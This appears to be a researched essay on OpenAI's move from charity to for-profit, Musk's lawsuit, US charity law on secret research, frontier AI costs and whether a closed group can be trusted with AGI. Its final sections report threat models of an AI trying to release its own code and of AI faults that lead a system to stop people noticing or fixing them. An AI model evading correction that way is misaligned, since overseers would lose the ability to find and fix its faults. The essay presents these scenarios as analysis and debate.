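Musk proposed the $1 billion figure because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google's spending, and he told his co-founders that he would cover whatever other donors did not. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) said the charity had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total was roughly $135 million, or about 13% of the announced sum. Musk wrote on X in 2023 that he had given $100 million, and OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on the true figure at the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

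### The talks of 2017

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever doubted that OpenAI should remain purely a non-profit. In a short exchange with Brockman that touched on theft, secrecy and money, Musk forwarded a news story about China's AI plans and commented that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman agreed that they had to change course. He proposed that OpenAI remain a research charity until the end of the year, then become a business that also made hardware, and finally become a government project.

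The talks broke down over control. According to a timeline published by OpenAI (2024), Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In September 2017 he had a public benefit corporation registered as the proposed new structure. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although he had said he didn't want it. In the same email they told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their decisions.

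Musk replied that they could either leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. OpenAI then tried to raise enough in donations.

Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars this way, but Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. He said that Holden Karnofsky, who had questioned the Singularity Institute's secrecy in 2011, might give a substantial sum, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, but Karnofsky had promised nothing.

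Brockman's private notes from 6 November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record a meeting at which Musk was much more pessimistic. Musk complained that he had provided 70% of the cash, and predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard the $10 billion figure. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a company with a social mission. He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

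Musk's lawyers quoted these notes as evidence of deceit. OpenAI replied that the two men refused Musk's terms because they did not want to mislead him. The notes partly support both sides. Brockman worried about being dishonest, but he also expected that Musk could correctly say that, in the end, they had not told him they still wanted a for-profit company without him.

OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in donations in 2018 but received slightly less than $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. The donors included foundations belonging to the investor Reid Hoffman and to Dustin Moskovitz, who also funded MIRI through Open Philanthropy. Altman testified that losing Musk's donations of $5 million a quarter left OpenAI very short of cash, The Mendocino Voice reported.

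In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI couldn't afford to compete, its open research might make things worse by helping Google for free. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, not counting computers. Google could copy any algorithm that OpenAI published and immediately run it on a much larger scale. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for it. Musk agreed, but the others at OpenAI didn't want to work for Tesla, and he left the board in February.

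### A company inside the charity

OpenAI was publishing most of its research when it released its charter that April. In the charter, it told the public it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that it would instead share more of its work on safety, policy and standards. Bostrom had recommended a similar division the year before.

The charter also said that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because work on policy and safety alone would not be enough. This made the charity much more expensive to run, because it had committed itself to keeping up with Google. But if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, the charter said OpenAI would stop competing and help it.

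In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the charity. Investors could receive a share of its profits up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Anything beyond that would go to the charity. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a limit of 50 times.

The charity's board governed the company. Only a minority of its members could own stakes, and those members could not vote when the investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the mission came first, even if they lost all their money. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the shares if safety required it.

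These were unusually strong safeguards on paper. They also created a large group of people who would become rich if the company succeeded. Hoffman, for example, sat on the charity's board and was one of the company's first investors.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first withheld a major model in February 2019, a month before it announced its capped-profit company. GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam and false news, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger versions in May and August while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. In November it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built a similar model with about $50,000 worth of computing power, so the delay had protected the public for a few months at most.

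In 2020 OpenAI published a long paper on its next model, GPT-3, that gave the model's size and described its training data, but it kept the weights private and sold access over the internet. Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, received an exclusive licence to the underlying technology. The report on GPT-4 in March 2023 did not even disclose the model's size, hardware or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. The day after the launch, Sutskever told a journalist that competition was the more important reason for the moment, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

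In his first legal complaint against OpenAI, quoted by Public Citizen (2024), Musk alleged that only OpenAI and, he believed, Microsoft knew the design of GPT-4, and that it was kept secret for commercial reasons.

The company structure was probably not the original cause of the secrecy, because Sutskever's email, the charter and the first decision to withhold GPT-2 all came before OpenAI announced the company. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after the announcement. Companies can also be open. Meta and DeepSeek both have owners who want a profit, and both have released the weights of powerful models.

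The for-profit company changed OpenAI's reason for secrecy and how long that secrecy was likely to last. Once OpenAI depended on sales and investment, it had a motive to keep secrets that its safety staff would have been happy to share. It could release GPT-2 once the feared misuse had failed to appear, but a commercial secret stays valuable as long as competitors want it, even if publishing it would be safe.

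The growing importance of scale also caused both changes. It meant that OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, and that Google could make more use of a published discovery than the small charity that had made it. OpenAI might therefore have become secretive even if donors had paid for everything.

### The board removes Altman

The hardest test of the 2019 safeguards came on 17 November 2023, when four of the six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave the public no examples. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later testified at Musk's trial about concerns over Altman's truthfulness, according to AP.

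The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and the investors could not overrule it. But Microsoft, which had by then invested or committed about $13 billion, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

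Altman was chief executive again within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the crisis to a breakdown in trust, not to a dispute about the safety of OpenAI's products. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings.

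The directors may have been wrong about Altman, or they may have been right and explained themselves badly. Either way, the charity's legal control gave them little power when nearly all the staff and the main investor opposed them. If they had held firm, they might have been left running a company with no researchers, while the same people built the same models at Microsoft.

### What the foundation controls now

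In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run and control the business, leaving the non-profit as a rich charity with other projects. Any change had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law in those states.

Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a group that included former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, argued that OpenAI's restructuring plan would violate its certificate of incorporation and take away the two officials' power to protect the public. OpenAI gave way in May 2025, telling California's attorney general that the non-profit would keep control of the business and own a large part of it (OpenAI, 2025).

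The two attorneys general agreed to the restructuring in October 2025, subject to conditions. Under the resulting arrangement, the OpenAI Foundation has these powers and rights:

- **Choosing the directors.** The foundation's special class of share lets it appoint and remove every director of the company, OpenAI Group PBC.
- **Stopping a release.** The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
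- **Priority for the mission.** The company has the same mission as the foundation. On questions of safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- **A share of the wealth.** Besides its 26% stake, the foundation has the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The California Attorney General (2025) also required the foundation's directors to act with loyalty and care towards the mission and the public. The company must keep publishing the charter, but these powers do not require it to publish its research. In the charter, OpenAI says it expects to publish less.

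The restructuring abolished the limits on investors' profits, and the foundation gave up its claim to everything above those limits. In return it received ordinary shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in May that the foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But if OpenAI made the almost unlimited profits that its founders imagined, the foundation would get about a quarter of them, plus whatever its right to extra shares is worth, instead of the nearly all it would have received under the old arrangement.

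The mission also has narrower protection than before. Responding to the May plan, critics at Not For Private Gain pointed out that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation do not have to put its mission first. The October conditions fixed this for safety and security, but on other questions the directors may balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The same people may also sit on both boards, since the terms agreed with Delaware require only two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board. If most of the foundation's directors also run the company, the foundation can hardly supervise it independently.

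### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in a California court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court in August. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which obliged OpenAI to use them for a non-profit that served the public. He said Altman and Brockman had broken this trust and enriched themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

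OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had made a binding promise to remain purely a non-profit, and that the mission needed far more money than a non-profit could raise, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). The emails helped their case, because Musk had suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" in November 2015 and had tried to control a for-profit OpenAI in 2017. The lawyers also said he had acted improperly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a competing business.

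On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim about the charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). His claims could survive only if the harm had come to light after cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). By then, OpenAI's for-profit company had been publicly known for more than two years. Musk maintained that the real betrayal came later, with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had thought this plausible enough to refuse OpenAI's earlier requests to dismiss the case, according to the Daily Journal.

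The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. It also didn't decide on Microsoft's role or OpenAI's complaint about Musk's own conduct, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI's lawyer said afterwards that the jury had found Musk's stories to be false, and Musk said that everyone knew the founders had stolen a charity, but the verdict supports neither statement.

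Musk promised to appeal but could not do so immediately because the court has yet to decide other claims in the same lawsuit, mostly about unfair competition. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) says that he asked the judge on 19 May for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. As of August, when that account ends, she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. An appeal that Musk's company xAI filed last summer concerns a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

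### Cost, motives or weak oversight

The best evidence that OpenAI's original non-profit model was never affordable comes from Musk, who had every reason to argue at the trial that a pure charity could have succeeded. In December 2018 he told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that OpenAI needed billions a year or should "forget it". World Auto Forum's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk* reports Altman's testimony that OpenAI has since raised $175 billion from private investors. That is about 1,300 times what the charity had received in donations.

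This doesn't prove that OpenAI had to change when it did. Brockman thought in November 2017 that $150 million would be enough for the following year and that more money would not speed up the work. If the donors had really given $1 billion, it would have lasted more than six years at that rate. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively, though some of that may have come from investors. A purely charitable OpenAI could probably have afforded to train GPT-2 and even GPT-3, but not to stay among the leaders after that. Donations would have fallen short because OpenAI insisted on leading, and a charity that studied other developers' models or helped them with safety would have needed far less.

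The evidence about the founders' motives is harder to interpret because they had mixed aims from the start. Altman's first email to Musk in May 2015 already proposed a non-profit with "startup-like compensation" for its researchers. Sutskever and Brockman's admission about financial returns is important because they made it privately and against their own interests. But they made it while refusing Musk control, when accepting would have been easier and perhaps more profitable. On openness, Sutskever had explained his intentions within a month of the launch. Donors and new employees who believed the public statements had some reason to feel misled, but Musk had agreed in writing that OpenAI need not share its science.

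Weak oversight best explains why these private aims mattered so much. According to the registration form, OpenAI had three directors in August 2017: Musk, Altman and the charity's president, Christopher Clark. Under the bylaws, the directors elected and removed one another. Musk and Altman both wanted to run the new company, and Musk wanted to own most of it, so two of the three people with a duty to protect the charity had a personal interest in the outcome. In 2015 Altman had planned to add two outsiders to the board, but the form lists none.

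Independent directors might have insisted on a better bargain while the charity still owned everything, although they could not have made computers cheaper and OpenAI would probably still have needed investors. They could have told donors in 2017 that the founders were discussing a for-profit company, asked outsiders to value the charity's technology, and kept investors and executives off the board that supervised them. By 2023 the directors had to act against hundreds of employees and a partner worth trillions of dollars. The attorneys general did better in 2025 than the board had done in 2023. They were able to keep the foundation in control because OpenAI needed their approval and could not hire, outbid or replace them.

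## Can a charity do secret research, and can it pay for advanced AI?

An American charity may keep its research secret, but it will then find it hard to qualify as a scientific organisation for tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which most US charities want. Losing the exemption would add little to a research charity's own tax bill, because gifts don't count as taxable income. It would do more harm to fundraising, since donors could no longer deduct their gifts and some foundations prefer to fund exempt groups.

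### When research serves the public

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2012) lists the purposes that qualify for tax exemption, including charitable, scientific and educational work. An organisation needs only one of these purposes, but it must serve a public interest and keep its earnings out of private hands. It must also give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, a detailed statement of what it plans to do.

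An AI research group would most naturally apply as a scientific organisation, which has to do research "in the public interest". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2019), research can meet that standard in any of three ways:

- The organisation makes the results available to everyone on equal terms, including any patents, copyrights, processes or formulae.
- It does the research for the federal government, or for a state or local one.
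- It aims the research at benefiting the public, for example by helping to educate university students, publishing scientific information or looking for a cure for a disease.

The last of these may allow some secrecy, but another rule in the same regulation removes much of that freedom. A search for a cure qualifies with no mention of publication, and a group trying to prevent an AI catastrophe could argue that its work is similar. However, a group can't qualify as a scientific organisation if it keeps control of "more than an insubstantial portion" of the patents, copyrights, processes and formulae from its research without making them available to the public. It may give one company exclusive use of an invention only if the public can't practicably benefit any other way.

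Lantern, the imaginary charity with twenty researchers, would probably fail this test because, although it publishes a sixty-page design plan, it withholds most of what it has invented. It holds the copyright in its code, and its cheap training algorithm is a process. The weights are harder to classify because it is unclear whether anyone can own the copyright in them.

Under a 1976 IRS ruling, *Rev. Rul. 76-296*, a charity doing research that businesses pay for must promptly publish substantially all the results that would be useful to the public, though it can wait for the sponsor to apply for a patent. If it withholds the results because the sponsor wants to keep them as a business secret, the IRS treats the project as an unrelated business. A charity can run such a business and pay tax on the profits, but it loses its exemption if the business becomes its main purpose.

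That ruling doesn't cover a charity that withholds its own discovery because publication would be dangerous. The IRS reasoned that the public benefits from research by learning the results, and that reasoning counts against any secret project. Lantern could answer that the public is better off if nobody learns how to build a dangerous machine. A tax official would then have to decide whether the danger was real.

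Lantern might do better to apply as a charitable organisation. The legal meaning of "charitable" includes advancing science and lessening the burdens of government, and the rule against keeping inventions applies to groups that want to qualify as scientific. It is uncertain whether the IRS would accept this from a group that spent nearly all its money on research. MIRI kept its exempt status throughout its secretive years, so a charity can withhold a good deal in practice. However, MIRI also published papers and ran workshops.

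Government contracts are another option, since research for a government in the United States meets the public-interest standard without a separate duty to publish. In the case behind a 1965 IRS ruling, though, government agencies released over 90% of the material in the charity's reports. Lantern could also give up 501(c)(3) status and remain a non-profit under state law. It could then keep its inventions, if its donors accepted losing their tax deductions.

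### What a charity has to disclose

An exempt charity must let anyone read its application for exemption, its correspondence with the IRS about that application, and its last three years of annual returns, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. In each return, the charity describes what its three largest programmes achieved, according to the IRS's 2008 instructions. It also reports its spending and the pay of its senior staff. A reader can learn from the return that Lantern spent $6 million on "research into safe AI", but not whether the research was good.

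Most charities can keep their donors' names private, but private foundations must disclose them. A charity that gets nearly all its money from one or two people may count as a private foundation, so a secretive group with very few backers may have to name them.

A charity can ask the IRS to withhold trade secrets and processes from the public copy of its application. The IRS agrees if disclosure would harm the organisation, according to LegalFix's *Withholding of certain information from public inspection*, which reproduces the rule. The IRS also withholds information if disclosing it would harm national defence. Neither ground quite fits a charity that fears a careless outsider might use its research and destroy the world. In practice, Lantern could describe its activities in detail and leave out the algorithm.

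State attorneys general can look much further inside a charity. Section 12588 of the California Government Code lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purposes, and demand records and testimony under oath. Section 12598 makes the attorney general the main supervisor of charities in the state, with power to sue them, recover the cost of the case, and suspend or revoke their registration.

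In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that for OpenAI this means "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings spent more than a year on OpenAI's restructuring and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis. An official with these powers can examine a secretive charity without publishing what it hides. But the powers are better suited to finding misspent money than a mistake in a safety argument. OpenAI also attracted attention because it was famous and wanted to reorganise, so a quiet charity of twenty people might never be reviewed.

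### The price of a leading model

Cost is a bigger obstacle than the law. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023.

These estimates cover only the final run, when the developer already knows what to do. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final runs of models it released. The rest included spending on experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total costs of about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI.

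Spending has risen steeply since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the large cloud companies' capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion, based on figures that Fortune reported.

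Even the leading AI developers need outside money to build the infrastructure they are planning. It will cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits and possibly more than they can raise, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A single one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip.

LawZero is among the best-funded AI charities. Together with its earlier donations, the 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany bring its total to about US$250 million. Anthropic's $10 billion a quarter works out at about $109 million a day. If LawZero spent at that rate, its money would run out in 2.3 days. The same sum gives these results for other organisations:

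| Organisation and money | How long it would last at Anthropic's rate |
|---|---|
| MIRI's planned budget for 2026, $8 million | Less than 2 hours |
| LawZero's funding at its launch, nearly $30 million | Less than 7 hours |
| LawZero's total, about $250 million | 2.3 days |
| Safe Superintelligence's total, over $7 billion | About 9 weeks |
| The OpenAI Foundation's assets, $167 billion | About 4 years |

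This comparison is a little unfair to the charities, because Anthropic's computing bill also covers running its models for millions of customers. In 2025, about 60% of the bill went on developing models. If that share was the same in late 2026, LawZero could have matched Anthropic's spending on research computing for almost four days.

### Organisations that test the limits

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 researchers in Montreal. Its first donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, who had also given money to the Singularity Institute (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). By February 2026 it was raising money to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, 200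 of them would use up LawZero's $250 million in five years and leave nothing for large computers.

LawZero's main output so far is published theory, which it can develop and publish with the money it has. It hopes that its Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating whether their proposed actions would cause harm. Bengio estimates that a full-scale Scientist AI would need billions, so somebody much richer than LawZero would have to build it.

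The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA promised it $152 million for a five-year project to build open models for scientists. That November Ai2 released Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters, together with the training data and code. Ai2 estimated that the training would cost about $2.75 million at market prices for computing, less than a hundredth of what Grok 4 cost. Olmo 3 competed well with other open models of its size, but the leading closed models were far more capable.

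EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and became a non-profit institute in 2023. Its Pythia models are small, with at most 12 billion parameters, but it released copies saved throughout their training so that researchers could study how a model changes as it learns. In 2025 EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed material relevant to biological weapons from training data. The models trained on the remaining data contained much less knowledge of the subject, and it was difficult to add that knowledge through later training. This was useful safety research on a small budget, and the researchers published their methods and models.

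Safe Superintelligence is secretive, unlike Ai2 and EleutherAI, and has far more money. It raised its first $1 billion in 2024, within months of its founding. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, its chief executive, Ilya Sutskever, argued that its larger rivals' lead in computing for research is smaller than their lead in total spending, because they have to spend much of their money on serving customers and on engineers and sales staff for their products.

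A charity could also save money by not having customers, but it couldn't raise money the way a company can. When Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, started a research company called Advanced Machine Intelligence, it raised $1.03 billion in under three months, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is about 34 times what LawZero had at its launch. LeCun and Bengio shared a Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, so their scientific standing probably doesn't explain the difference. LeCun's investors own part of a company that might become enormously valuable, whereas Bengio's donors own no part of LawZero and, if it succeeds, will benefit no more than people who gave nothing.

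### Why donors rely on reputation

Donors to secret research can't see what they are paying for. Suppose ten secretive groups each ask for $10 million, and only two would use it well. A donor who can't tell them apart will value a grant to any of them at a fifth of what a grant to a good group is worth. The two good groups may then give up and join companies, which makes the remaining applicants worse on average. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars.

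Reputation is the obvious way to tell the groups apart. Bengio and Sutskever can raise money for unproven ideas because other researchers have spent years testing and building on their published work. A secretive charity can rely on a famous founder's reputation, but its younger staff won't build their own while they publish nothing. If the founder leaves, donors have little reason to trust their successor.

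Reputation is good evidence that somebody can do excellent research, but much weaker evidence that a new and untested design is safe. In January 2026 Bengio said that his recent work had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Most donors had no way to check whether this optimism was justified, because he had still not published the mathematics in April.

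LawZero's fundraising fits this account fairly well. In February Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer", when outsiders could judge the project mainly by Bengio's name and his general description of it. LawZero announced its mathematical case in July, and the $300 million followed in September. The governments may have seen the work privately beforehand, so publication may not be what persuaded them, but it at least let independent experts criticise the case before the money arrived.

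Investors in secretive companies have the same problem but better ways to cope with it. They can demand a look at the research, as NVIDIA did before it invested in Safe Superintelligence. They can back twenty companies, lose money on nineteen and still do well. MIRI's donors still don't know whether the research programme it abandoned in 2020 was worth funding, but investors eventually find out whether they were right, because a company has to sell something or be worth buying.

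A secretive charity could give donors some evidence of progress without revealing its methods. If its AI solved a well-known mathematical problem, for instance, the charity could publish only the proof. That would show that the system was capable, but not that it was safe. It would also alert rivals that the charity had found something worth copying.

### Where more money could come from

The cheapest solution is to need less computing. If final training runs are about 10% of research computing, as they were at OpenAI, developing a model like Grok 4 would take about $4.9 billion of computing in all. Lantern's algorithm, which makes training ten times cheaper, would reduce that to $490 million, still about twice what LawZero has raised. Lantern could also skip many of the experiments by copying what has already worked for the leading developers, but it would then be behind them, which is little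 use to a group that wants to build safe AI before anyone builds the dangerous kind. And if one of those developers found the same algorithm, it could train ten times as much for the same money.

A charity can avoid this race by studying safety with small models or theory, as EleutherAI and LawZero do. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one, so someone eventually has to test it at full scale. The charity will usually have to persuade a large developer to do that.

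Companies sometimes donate computing power. NVIDIA's share of the Ai2 award consists largely of equipment, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips for an EleutherAI model in 2022. These gifts are tiny compared with the companies' own spending, and a donor can stop giving whenever paying customers want the chips. Chipmakers also have a commercial reason to support open models, because everyone who downloads one needs hardware to run it, but they get no comparable benefit from a charity that doesn't publish its work.

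Governments are the only donors that could plausibly pay for a leading model and also want it kept secret, but they would expect to control it. LawZero, which hoped to avoid political pressure, now depends on two governments for most of its money. So far they have paid for research, but a government that spent tens of billions would want a say in who used the result and for what. Leo Szilard's experience is a warning. He first asked fellow physicists to keep their work secret voluntarily, then helped persuade the US government to build the atomic bomb. In July 1945 he organised a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but the petition never reached the president.

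A charity with a large endowment would not have to depend on governments or customers. The OpenAI Foundation already has one, and it has promised $25 billion for health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Spending 5% of its $167 billion endowment each year would provide about $8.4 billion, roughly a fifth of Anthropic's current computing bill. The foundation could spend the capital instead, but Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's bill is growing fourfold every year. Matching that spending would use up the whole endowment in less than two years.

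Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. It would have to sell them to pay for a rival project, and if the project succeeded, its remaining shares might lose much of their value.

A smaller endowment is more realistic for a group that only does theory. With $1 billion, a charity could spend $50 million a year indefinitely, about six times MIRI's budget. It would never have to convince another donor that its secret work was any good. That would protect good research from impatient donors, but it would let a failing project continue for decades because nobody outside could cut off its money.

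## Should anyone trust a small closed group with advanced AI?

Donors who back a closed group building AGI risk their own money, but the group also risks the lives of people who never agreed to this and may never have heard of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo both think AGI could kill everyone, but Yudkowsky wanted any serious project to be almost completely closed, while Kokotajlo thinks it would be wrong for anyone to train AGI in secret.

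### Yudkowsky's six requirements

Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would need. He described several grades of performance on each of six requirements. The lowest grade he considered good enough was "adequate":

| Requirement | "Adequate" standard | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including every board member, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the AI if it tries to release the code. | Who the leaders are and what legal powers they have, but not what they believe |
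| Research closure | Everyone on the project agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know. | Whether the group publishes, but not what its staff tell their friends |
| Operational security | Even a major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. Staff pass government-style vetting, and the AI runs on guarded computers with no outside connection. | Whether hired experts can break in, but not whether a spy already has |
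| Commitment to the common good | Leaders aim for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Until then, they put avoiding disaster ahead of their own bright ideas. | Public statements and past behaviour |
| Alignment mindset | The technical lead has invented deep safety methods and has almost unlimited authority to use them. The project writes down its safety assumptions and keeps checking them. | The written assumptions, if experts may read them |
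| Resources | The project can finish its work two years before anyone else. | Money and computers, but not rivals' secret progress |

Yudkowsky wanted total closure because he expected a dangerous period of at least a year when the project would have a working AGI but could not yet make it safe enough for even the limited job of stopping anyone else from destroying the world with AGI. Anyone who obtained the code could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and kill everyone. If several governments obtained it, each would fear the others, and at least one would probably misjudge the danger. He thought leaked ideas could be almost as bad, because a careless group might use them to build a deadly AGI with a tenth of the labour.

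Success would give the group extraordinary power. Yudkowsky expected the first usable AGI to be a limited system that needed constant supervision and could not defend itself against a superintelligence. Its operators would therefore have to watch every other AGI project closely, and could veto any use of the technology they disliked. He thought operators with bad values could make the future worse than extinction, for instance by denying rights to nearly all conscious beings.

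In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had "literally zero projects they can join". He judged DeepMind closer than OpenAI to meeting several of his six requirements, but thought both fell hopelessly short on alignment mindset. When MIRI published his assessment in 2022, Rob Bensinger wrote that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six.

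Bensinger also doubted that an adequate project could exist without his knowing about it. If one appeared, he would probably want it to announce itself loudly, so that researchers and donors could support it instead of its competitors. Even people who want a project to be closed therefore have reasons to make its existence, leadership and general competence public.

### Checking a project against the list

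Resources are the easiest of the six to check. A charity's accounts show roughly how much computing power it can afford, but nobody can confirm that it has a two-year lead without knowing what its rivals have kept secret.

Outsiders could also test how well a group guards its work. One commenter on Yudkowsky's document suggested offering an employee a bonus for getting a secret out of another team, then seeing whether that team reported the suspicious questions. Such tests can expose a careless group, but a group that passes may still have a spy, as Los Alamos did.

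Alignment mindset is much harder to judge. Yudkowsky thought that people with only ordinary caution can't recognise somebody who thinks more deeply about safety, and often don't realise what they are missing. He concluded that a new project would essentially have to rely on him or Nate Soares to get this right. The only other person he seriously considered was Paul Christiano, whose complete alignment scheme he thought unworkable but deep.

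Yudkowsky may have been right, but a crank would make the same claim, and by his own argument most people couldn't tell the two apart. Testing the technical lead's foresight would be a partial remedy. Suppose that before each experiment, the lead at Lantern, the imaginary charity with twenty researchers, gave an outside referee a sealed prediction of what would go wrong. If her predictions were right much more often than her colleagues' were, donors would have some evidence of her skill without learning the design. They still wouldn't know whether she could foresee how a far more capable system would fail.

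Yudkowsky's standards give the technical lead so much power that it matters a lot who fills the role. Letting technical staff erase the AI protects the world from a foolish board that wants to publish everything, but not from a lead who is wrong about safety and has "effectively unlimited political capital" to overrule everyone else.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a secret project would probably end in disaster or in a dangerous concentration of power. He was thinking mainly of large companies, and expected events to unfold roughly like this:

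1. A company builds AGI and hides it for months. Its leaders fear a public backlash, faster competition and an order to stop, so they keep quiet while the AI speeds up their research.
2. Only a few dozen people are responsible for making the AI safe and finding out whether they have succeeded. The company's leaders and a few government officials decide which of their worries to take seriously. They consult hardly any outside experts, because each one might leak the secret.
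3. This group probably makes a serious mistake. Some faults lead an AI to stop people from noticing or fixing them, and one such fault could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its makers.
4. If the AI is safe after all, the same few people control it. They could use it to take over the US government, and later the world.

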